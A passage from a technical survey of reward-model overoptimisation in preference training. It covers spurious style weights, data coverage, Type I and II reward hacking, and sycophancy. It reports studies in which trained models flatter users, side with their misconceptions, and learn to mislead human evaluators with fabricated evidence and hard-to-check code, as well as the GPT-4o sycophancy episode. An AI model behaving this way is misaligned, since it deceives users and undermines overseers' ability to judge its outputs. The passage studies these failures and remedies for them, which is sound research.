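The solution is a = 3/7 ≈ 0.43 for the reading of quality and b = 2/7 ≈ 0.29 for style. Including style reduces the variance of the prediction error from 0.50 to 0.43, so a model trained to predict accurately will use it. A linear reward model trained on comparisons labelled by true quality weights the two in the same 3:2 ratio, because taking differences between independent responses doubles every variance and covariance.

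| Variance of the noise | Weight on the reading | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

A reward model puts more weight on style as quality becomes harder to detect. For example, if it detects the tone of a medical answer easily but its correctness poorly, it would give tone a large weight even if expert labellers had ignored tone.

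The effect of noise depends on where it occurs. Random labeller errors about quality make the labels less reliable, but they give style no weight in this example if the reward model measures quality exactly. If labellers instead use style to guess at quality, the reward model learns to reward style from their labels, as it does with biased labellers.

The weight on style is harmless as long as style remains evidence of quality. If the comparisons came from the reference policy, the score is the expected quality given m and s, so under π_β the average true reward rises as much as the average proxy reward. At equal KL, the gain in quality is about 7% larger than with a score that ignores style.

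The learned reward becomes misleading when the policy adds style without adding quality, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Adding two standard deviations of style raises the score by 0.57, more than the 0.43 gained from improving quality by one standard deviation. This can happen even if the reward model has made the best possible use of its data.

Moya and colleagues built a neural-network experiment with this structure. Ten causal features were noisy readings of a hidden quality variable. The spurious features included one shortcut with a noise scale of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features. A fixed random network then mixed all the features, so the model could not directly tell which were which. After ordinary preference training, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted.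 When the experimenters reversed the correlation for all pairs, the model chose correctly only about 25% of the time.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. One is estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of comparisons and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number. The other is the gap between the weights that unlimited training data would produce and the best weights for the deployment data. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not change this gap. In the noisy-quality example, a million extra comparisons would only make the estimate of the 0.29 weight more precise.

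How much harm this does depends on how the data change. To a first approximation, the change in the DPO objective is

(β/2) · θ_s · (change in μ_s),

provided the statistics of the causal features stay the same. Take the third row of the earlier table, where the weight on style is 0.40. If the average style difference goes from +0.40 to −0.40 after deployment, the average margin between better and worse responses falls from 0.56 to 0.24. If it stays at +0.40, nothing is lost.

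Like the theorem, the claim about data is conditional. If the optimum under unlimited data puts no weight on spurious features, any such weight in a trained model is estimation error, and more comparisons will reduce it.

The neural-network experiment supports the claim in the case of noisy quality. Accuracy under the reversed correlation plateaued as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. A related experiment with linear models is harder to interpret. Its labels depended only on causal features, yet accuracy under the reversed correlation settled just below chance with up to 50,000 comparisons. The fitting procedure limited the overall size of the weights. If that limit was binding, it would have spread weight across correlated features, much as early stopping does, which may explain why more data did not help.

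Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO to choose between two hotels. The labels followed a utility based on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Street number, building age, lobby size and similar details did not affect utility but had a correlation of 0.99 with it during training. The model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs when the correlation was the same, 74% when the details were unrelated to utility and 64% when the correlation was reversed. The details so rarely disagreed with utility that the comparisons gave the model little information for telling the two apart. All the runs used 5,000 ordinary comparisons, so they do not show whether more would have helped. Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, weakens the correlation by adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

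### Evidence from edited responses

These experiments used artificial features. In real preference data, length was the first feature to draw attention. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length correlates with preference labels in the datasets used to train reward models. As the definition by intervention implies, such a correlation cannot distinguish useful length from padding.

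Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models by editing responses to vary five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to increase the feature, then rewrite the result to reduce it again. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the human preference.

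They measured two quantities:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Across the five features, skew exceeded 60%. Miscalibration for the four reward models averaged 39.4%, where random guessing would give 50%, but results varied widely between features. Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models did not favour jargon overall but penalised it much less than people did. Reward models preferred the version structured with lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, so structure was not spurious for these queries by the interventional test.

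Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between two responses with the choice between them. On average, people slightly disliked the features that a reward model favoured. The mean correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances like these. This interpretation calls for caution because, in the linear theory, a feature's weight depends on how much the imbalance differs from what quality would predict, and the counts do not control for quality. The counts are compatible with biased labellers, reward models that measure quality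 poorly, or both.

The comparison with people is also limited because a longer version can contain more than padding. In the paper's example about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer adds a recommended duration and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

Human judgements of individual pairs were noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random between two responses would average 0.75. The judges scored 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, although they could also declare a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance. Some of the measured miscalibration for these two features probably reflects uncertain human labels. The gap in skew for length, 60.1% against 33.7%, is more reliable, because random errors in single judgements tend to average out over 100 pairs and would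 pull the human figure towards 50%.

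## Directions the comparison data do not cover

A reward model can also misjudge a feature because the comparisons contain too little information about it. Aouad and colleagues' law relates the achievable gain to the number of comparisons, but what varies within the comparisons also matters. A reward model cannot learn how much labellers value accuracy from a million pairs that differ only in tone. Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons vary along the directions in which the optimised policy will move.

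### The information matrix

Suppose the true reward is linear, so that r(x, y) = θ*ᵀφ(x, y), where φ lists the features of a response and θ* their true weights. A comparison then depends only on Δφ, the difference between the features of its two responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, summarise the n comparisons in a dataset by the matrix

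Σ_D = the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the n comparisons.

For any unit vector v, vᵀΣ_D v is the average squared difference between paired responses along v. Paired responses therefore hardly differ along eigenvectors of Σ_D with small eigenvalues.

If a labeller picks the first response with probability p, the comparison adds p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ to the Fisher information, which determines how precisely the data can fix the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is ¼ for an even choice and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. With near-even choices, the learned weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a standard error of about

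2/√(nλ).

In a hypothetical example, paired responses always differ by one unit in some feature, so its eigenvalue λ is 1. The standard error is then 0.02 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.5 with 16. If the responses differ by one unit in only 16 of 10,000 pairs, λ is 0.0016, so the standard error is also 0.5.

To see what this means for a policy π, let u be its displacement, the average features of its responses minus those of the reference policy's. The learned weights θ̂ predict a gain of θ̂ᵀu, while the true gain is θ*ᵀu. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

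|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ_D · ‖u‖_Σ_D⁻¹, where ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv).

Zhu and colleagues use this inequality to prove their main theorem. The first factor is the parameter error, measured so that errors in directions where the data hardly vary count for little. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this factor is at most a constant times √((k + log(1/δ))/n), where k is the number of features. The constant is larger if rewards can differ enough to make some choices nearly certain.

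The second factor is the length of the displacement in the norm defined by the inverse of the information matrix. A unit displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has length 1/√λ, which is 1 when λ is 1 and 25 when λ is 0.0016. If λ is zero, the inequality gives no bound.

In the Gaussian model of amplification, this second factor has a simple interpretation if each comparison pairs two independent responses from the reference policy. Σ_D then approaches twice the covariance matrix of that policy's features, and the squared displacement uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u equals the KL divergence. A KL budget therefore limits the error in the predicted gain, because KL divergence grows fastest in the directions that the data cover least. This is the most favourable case for a KL penalty. The equality fails if the comparisons come from other models, as they do when developers reuse an existing dataset.

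### Covering one policy or every policy

Training chooses the policy π̂ with the highest predicted value Ĵ. Its shortfall relative to the best policy π* is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)],

since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*). The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one.

Single-policy coverage means that the displacement of π* is small in the norm defined by the inverse information matrix, which controls only the first bracket. All-policy coverage requires the same of every policy that training might choose, so it controls both brackets. Plain maximisation of a fitted reward needs all-policy coverage because errors in the reward affect which policy it chooses. Pessimistic algorithms can work with only single-policy coverage.

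Zhu and colleagues show the difference with four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, which determines the weight of feature 2 accurately. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about feature 1. Response 3 is one point better, but response 2 still has a 27% chance of winning. If response 2 wins and n is large, maximum likelihood almost always gives feature 1 a positive weight. The trained policy then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least one point compared with response 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and for large n it is about 0.27.

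The data cover the best response well. Measured in the inverse of the information matrix, the displacement from response 3 is about 1 for response 4 and √n for response 2. The example has only one comparison about feature 1, however large the dataset becomes. If a fixed share of the comparisons were about feature 1, the error would shrink as n grew.

### Many small errors at once

Real responses have many features, and modest errors in their weights add up. In an invented example, the reference policy's responses vary in 21 independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. The true weight is 1 for quality and 0 for the other 20 features. The comparisons come from an older model, whose responses varied widely in quality but seldom in the other features. The learned weight on quality is therefore accurate, but each of the other weights is estimated from the equivalent of 16 comparisons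 and has an error of 0.5.

The optimal policy shifts each feature in proportion to its learned weight, and the KL divergence is proportional to the sum of the squared shifts. Quality contributes 1 to the sum of squared weights and the other features contribute 20 × 0.25 = 5, so five sixths of the KL divergence comes from shifting features whose learned weights are noise. At a KL divergence of K nats, quality rises by √(2K/6), about 41% of the √(2K) possible if the policy shifted quality alone. At 8 nats, quality rises by 1.6 instead of 4, while the average proxy reward rises by 9.8. With 10,000 informative comparisons for each feature, the errors in the learned weights would be about 0.02 and the policy would achieve more than 99% of the possible gain in quality.

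In this example the errors waste the KL budget without lowering the true reward. Suppose instead that each of the twenty features reduces the true reward by half its square, as style did in the Gaussian illustration. With t = 1/β, the true gain becomes t − 2.5t², which peaks at only 0.1, after 0.12 nats of KL divergence. The peak was 2 with one such feature. The errors would barely affect the results of a held-out test on the older model's responses.

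### Why a direction lacks coverage

Some features differ between paired responses only rarely. More comparisons from the same source then reduce the error, but slowly. If a feature differs by one unit in 16 of every 10,000 pairs, reaching a standard error of 0.02 requires 6.25 million comparisons, compared with 10,000 if every pair differed by one unit.

If two features always vary together in the comparison data, more of the same data cannot separate their weights. Suppose longer answers are always better informed and, on suitable scales, the difference in length equals the difference in information in every pair. Each Δφ is then a multiple of (1, 1), and the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward model that puts all the weight on information predicts the same choices for these pairs as one that puts it all on length or splits it equally.

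These reward functions score added length differently when the information stays the same. One extra unit of length adds nothing under the first, half a point under the second and a full point under the third. This change, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The eigenvalue for (1, −1) is zero, which means the data do not cover that direction, so the inequality places no limit on the error. Gradient descent from zero weights splits the weight equally between length and information, and the policy can then increase its reward by padding its answers.

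Here spurious correlation and poor coverage are the same problem. Accurate labels can remove a spurious weight only if the two features sometimes vary separately, and coverage determines how much data this takes. If the differences in the two features have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the weight on length is about seven times as large as with no correlation, so estimating that weight equally precisely takes about 50 times as many comparisons.

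However, good coverage does not remove spurious weights caused by biased labellers or noisy measurements of quality. These weights can have very small standard errors and still push the policy towards spurious features.

The optimised policy may also produce responses unlike any in the data, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The information matrix does not reveal this, because its calculation assumes that the same weights apply to all responses. If the policy writes much longer answers than any in the data, more comparisons between short answers would increase the measured information without testing whether the weights hold for long ones.

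Zhu and colleagues extended their bound on the parameter error to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a curvature term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open how to remove it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cautions that methods based on the information matrix often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

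### Overrated and underrated responses

Chance errors in poorly covered regions can go in either direction. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two types of reward hacking on this basis:

- **Type I:** a poor response wins a comparison by chance, and training makes it much more likely.
- **Type II:** a good response loses by chance, and training makes it much less likely, even if the initial model was right to favour it.

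A proof shows that Type I and Type II failures can both happen with only three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, more than half of the data involves the best response, yet DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy) lose more than 0.15 in true reward with at least 10% probability. In the Type II example, the initial model is already the best policy in the class, and DPO and SimPO make it worse by more than 0.1, again with at least 10% probability. Adding a term to DPO that raises the probability of preferred responses does not prevent this.

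The results for DPO hold for every β because training keeps widening the gap between winner and loser when a response appears in only one comparison, as it does in an ordinary reward model. Only the limits that Rashidinejad and Tian place on the policy's parameters stop the gap from growing. Those limits also bound the KL divergence, so the failure does not require a large departure from the initial model.

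The 10% figure is 1/(e(1 + e)). One factor, 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, is the chance that a response one point worse wins a comparison. The other, 1/e ≈ 0.37, is about the chance that a pair expected to appear once in the dataset appears exactly once. This second factor suggests that, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, the critical pair stays rare however large the dataset is. Rashidinejad and Tian also allow the data to come from policies other than the initial one. They note that guarantees for a stronger divergence penalty assume data from the initial policy, so their result does not contradict those guarantees.

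### Fresh samples from the current policy

Poor coverage can be addressed by continuing to sample from the policy as it changes. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study what these samples contribute even without new labels. They measure coverage by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Global coverage requires this ratio to be bounded for every policy, while local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, but that local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model whose scores are bounded.

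The requirements differ because the two methods apply the KL penalty to different responses. RLHF estimates the divergence on the current policy's responses, so it penalises a move towards a response that the dataset lacks. DPO evaluates its loss only on responses in the dataset, so it can fail to penalise such a move. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β, whereas DPO's can be infinite. Rashidinejad and Tian object that this argument for DPO's failure relies on events whose probability approaches zero, so they constructed examples with a fixed probability of failure.

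Even local coverage can be weak. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(K/π(y | x)). At 1 nat, a response that the new policy gives a tenth of the time could have become more than 20,000 times as likely, and the comparison data may well contain nothing like it.

Their method, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The larger model's KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieved higher win rates on this task. The fresh responses helped restrain the policy but added no information about which responses people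 prefer.

Labelling fresh responses adds information about directions the comparison data do not cover. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels and updates the policy. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next responses vary more in the directions that matter for the target.

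Let C be the largest factor by which the target policy's features vary more than the starting policy's in any direction, and let R be the largest possible distance between their weights. Learning only from the starting policy's responses can take about C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, while the repeated procedure takes about the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε). For example, if C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the first method can take about 100,000 comparisons and the second about 5,000, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. Both methods need roughly C comparisons before they learn much, because the starting policy rarely produces the informative responses.

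The theory assumes linear features and labels that follow the true reward. Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead, so new labels do not correct a shared preference for length or confidence. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily over successive rounds.

Fresh labels should also correct the reward model's scores faster for overrated responses than for underrated ones. The policy produces overrated responses often, so labellers have many chances to reject them. Once training has made an underrated response unlikely, labellers may not see it again for a long time.

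### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers can also select pairs by how much information they would add. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference is largest when measured using the inverse of the information matrix. Classical experimental design offers related criteria. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region that plausibly contains the true weights, and G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted difference.

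*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that these criteria waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. For example, if the estimated difference is 2 ± 1.5, the first response is very probably better despite the wide interval, whereas at 0.1 ± 0.5 the winner is still unknown. Their greedy method therefore labels the pair whose margin of error most exceeds the size of its estimated difference.

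The paper illustrates the reduction in labels with k independent features, all with weight 1 except one with a small weight ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that uses only variance needs k/ε² labels to find the sign of every weight, while the paper's method needs k + 1/ε². For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

Finding the winner of every pair is a weaker goal than preventing overoptimisation. A reward model with the right sign for every weight can still make some weights too large, and the policy then uses too much of its KL budget on those features. Zhao and Jun do not determine how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it. Their method also chooses from a fixed pool of pairs, so it cannot cover responses that appear only after optimisation.

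Kim and colleagues combine selection with fresh sampling by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed design that keeps uncertainty low in every direction. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. Computing the design requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is a serious obstacle for long free-form text.

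Another approach is to search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate text one token at a time with a policy trained on the preferences, and steer it towards low reward. This tends to produce good responses with low scores, the error behind Type II reward hacking. They also train a policy on reversed preferences and steer it towards high reward, which tends to produce bad responses with high scores, the error behind Type I. Their method, REFORM, adds the failures it finds to the comparisons and retrains the reward model.

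Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to 7-billion-parameter reward models on two datasets about helpfulness and safety, using variants of only 5% of the training pairs. The retrained models were more robust to added verbosity, capitalisation, repetition and misspelling, and kept their accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But REFORM labels the new responses according to how it generated them, so a response meant to be good gets the wrong label if steering has made it worse. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the generated responses to improve their quality.

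## When style wins over factual accuracy

Factual accuracy is probably the quality that comparisons measure worst. A labeller can see at once whether an answer is fluent, confident and agreeable, but has to look up a date or a dosage to know whether it is right. In the noisy-quality example, the weight on style grew as quality became harder to detect. With factual accuracy, noise can enter twice, because labellers may miss errors when they compare answers and the reward model may then fail to detect errors when it scores them.

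The argument that preference training favours convincing answers over correct ones has five steps:

1. Labellers who work quickly miss factual errors, and they miss more of them when the wording is confident. Experiments with raters support this directly.
2. Their choices therefore reward confidence and agreement more than an informed reader's would. The evidence comes from analyses of ratings and comparison data, and is mostly correlational.
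3. A reward model fitted to those choices scores some convincing falsehoods above corrections. Tests of a commercial reward model show this directly.
4. Optimising the score makes the policy more convincing without making it more accurate. The evidence is mixed, since some forms of sycophancy grew under optimisation and others shrank.
5. People who judge the trained policy accept more of its wrong answers. A study with human evaluators found this on two tasks.

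### Errors that confident wording hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 texts, mostly model outputs, for ten types of error, including refusals, repetition and false statements. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusals lowered the rating most and factual errors much less. As an attention check, some texts answered a different prompt from the one shown. The crowdworkers checking for errors marked these texts as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. A bad overall impression evidently affected their judgement of the facts.

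In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
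| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the order that careful checking gave. Their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they could do little checking. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses at a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to look for seven types of error in two texts.

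The careful figures, 12.5% and 24.6%, come from a small sample. If the 300 responses were spread evenly over the experiment's five instructions, these percentages represent at most about 7 and 15 responses. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but we can't tell from the correlation which caused the other. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the two models differ in many other ways.

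### Agreeable falsehoods

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness training data. They used GPT-4 to rate each pair of responses on 23 features. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped a response win.

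"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model preferred a sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The second comparison is better evidence of a bias towards sycophancy, because a preference for any explanation over none could account for much of the 95%.

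Five crowdworkers also compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They did not hold the misconception and could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe because Sharma and colleagues had used a related reward model to select each sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples.

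"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found that optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. It measured whether an assistant adjusts its feedback to the user's tastes, changes its answers to fit the user's beliefs, and repeats the user's mistakes. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples reduced changed answers and repeated mistakes, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, adjusted feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The covariance identity allows either result, because a policy's agreeable responses can be worse in other ways and so earn less reward.

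The harm from imperfect scoring was clearest when replies were sampled from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, best-of-4,096 sampling with Claude 2's reward model still chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an oracle that always preferred the truth. Adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers made the reward model's choices less sycophantic. Its default scores therefore did not fully reflect the information it had about truth.

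### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that the human study by Sharma and colleagues used replies from a model instructed to deceive. They wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce misleading answers without such instructions.

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. The first was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the second was to write programs. For 250 questions per task, human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

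| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Incorrect judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase there reflects errors becoming more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' judgements became less accurate than random guessing.

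After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more persuasive fabricated evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than reinforcement learning itself.

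A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could fully check an answer within the three-minute limit. The programming reward only simulated human feedback, using tests instead of human votes. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people.

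### Evidence from newer models

These three human studies used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages do not apply to current systems, but the tendency has persisted in at least some newer models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to final releases. Base models rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so at least some of the time. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

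The post-trained checkpoints include models after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that preference optimisation is not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues had also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

Measurements like these describe how models behave, but not whether people are misled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. Experiments that give people a realistic amount of time to check current models' answers would address that gap.

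### A minority preference for hedging

A small amount of bias can cause trouble. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built two comparison datasets. In most pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed instructions correctly. In the rest, which made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of the other, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

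They trained reward models on each dataset and optimised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against them. With 20% hedging pairs, correctness rose at first, then fell as training continued and hedging words multiplied. Late in training, the model answered a riddle with "possibly" in almost every clause. With 10%, further optimisation still reduced correctness, though less sharply. A program judged correctness by checking whether responses followed the instructions, so the experiment does not measure factual accuracy. It also rewarded hedging, whereas Hosking and colleagues' raters favoured confidence, but the same process can amplify either style, depending on the labels.

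Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such failures to oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to equally good responses. Suppose that quality u comes in whole-number levels and the proxy reward for a given prompt is

r = s·u + η,

where s is the gap between levels and η is a stylistic error always smaller than s/2 in size. Every better response then outscores every worse one. But if η is uniformly distributed, two equally good responses differ by more than a tenth of s 81% of the time. When all the responses in a GRPO group are equally good, style therefore supplies the entire training signal.

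A real reward model can be much worse than this idealised one. When Skywork V1 scored answers to a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, it gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

Their remedy, reward clustering, turns continuous scores into a few levels:

- It scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and uses the spread to estimate uncertainty.
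- It groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount.
- It replaces each score with the rank of its group.

Clustering lengthened training by about 15%. In the hedging experiment, it reduced hedging and preserved correctness. Across four existing reward models, three benchmarks and two values of β, it improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none worse by that margin. This criterion is lenient because each result comes from only three runs. In one setting, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after one run failed, but this did not count as a regression because the standard deviation was 28.3 points.

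Clustering removes differences in reward that the reward model cannot support, but it adds no factual knowledge. It could put the answers Farah and Sock in the same group, which would remove the wrong answer's small advantage but give the policy no reason to prefer the right one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One case from a deployed system involved approval from users themselves. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

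The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, according to OpenAI's post, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Lambert recounts that offline benchmarks looked good and that users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, preferred the new model. Expert testers thought the new model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that the testers' instructions told them to focus on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

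The release, the behaviour, the added signal and the test results are documented, but the cause of the behaviour is less certain. OpenAI attributed it to changes that weakened the primary reward signal and to paying too much attention to short-term feedback. Testing this would take two training runs that differed only in the thumbs-up signal. Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve, but he describes this as an intuition.

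The episode is also not a clear case of overoptimisation in the strict sense. Adding user votes changed the proxy, so the update could have been worse even at the same strength of optimisation. The A/B tests were favourable, but when both the reward and the final test depend on immediate approval, the test can favour the biased model instead of detecting the bias.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more guardrails for honesty. It also noted that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

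### Style as part of what users want

Lambert argues that a pleasant, readable answer has value whatever its effect on benchmarks. When he compared open models before and after DPO, the answers after DPO kept the same facts but put the definition first and added headings and numbered lists. An informed reader could reasonably prefer these answers, just as the human judges in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" preferred answers with lists.

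Human votes can reward a model's style even when the model is not especially capable. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had placed second there, but the entry was an experimental variant that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model later ranked far lower, as Lambert recounts.

Leaderboards can estimate how much of a rating comes from style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

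P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·(s_A − s_B)).

Here θ is each model's rating, s measures a stylistic feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. In a hypothetical example, γ is 0.25 per standard deviation of length and two models have equal ratings. The model whose answers are one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes. Without the style term, its rating would be about 43 Elo points above the other's. Chatbot Arena has published style-controlled rankings that include such a term.

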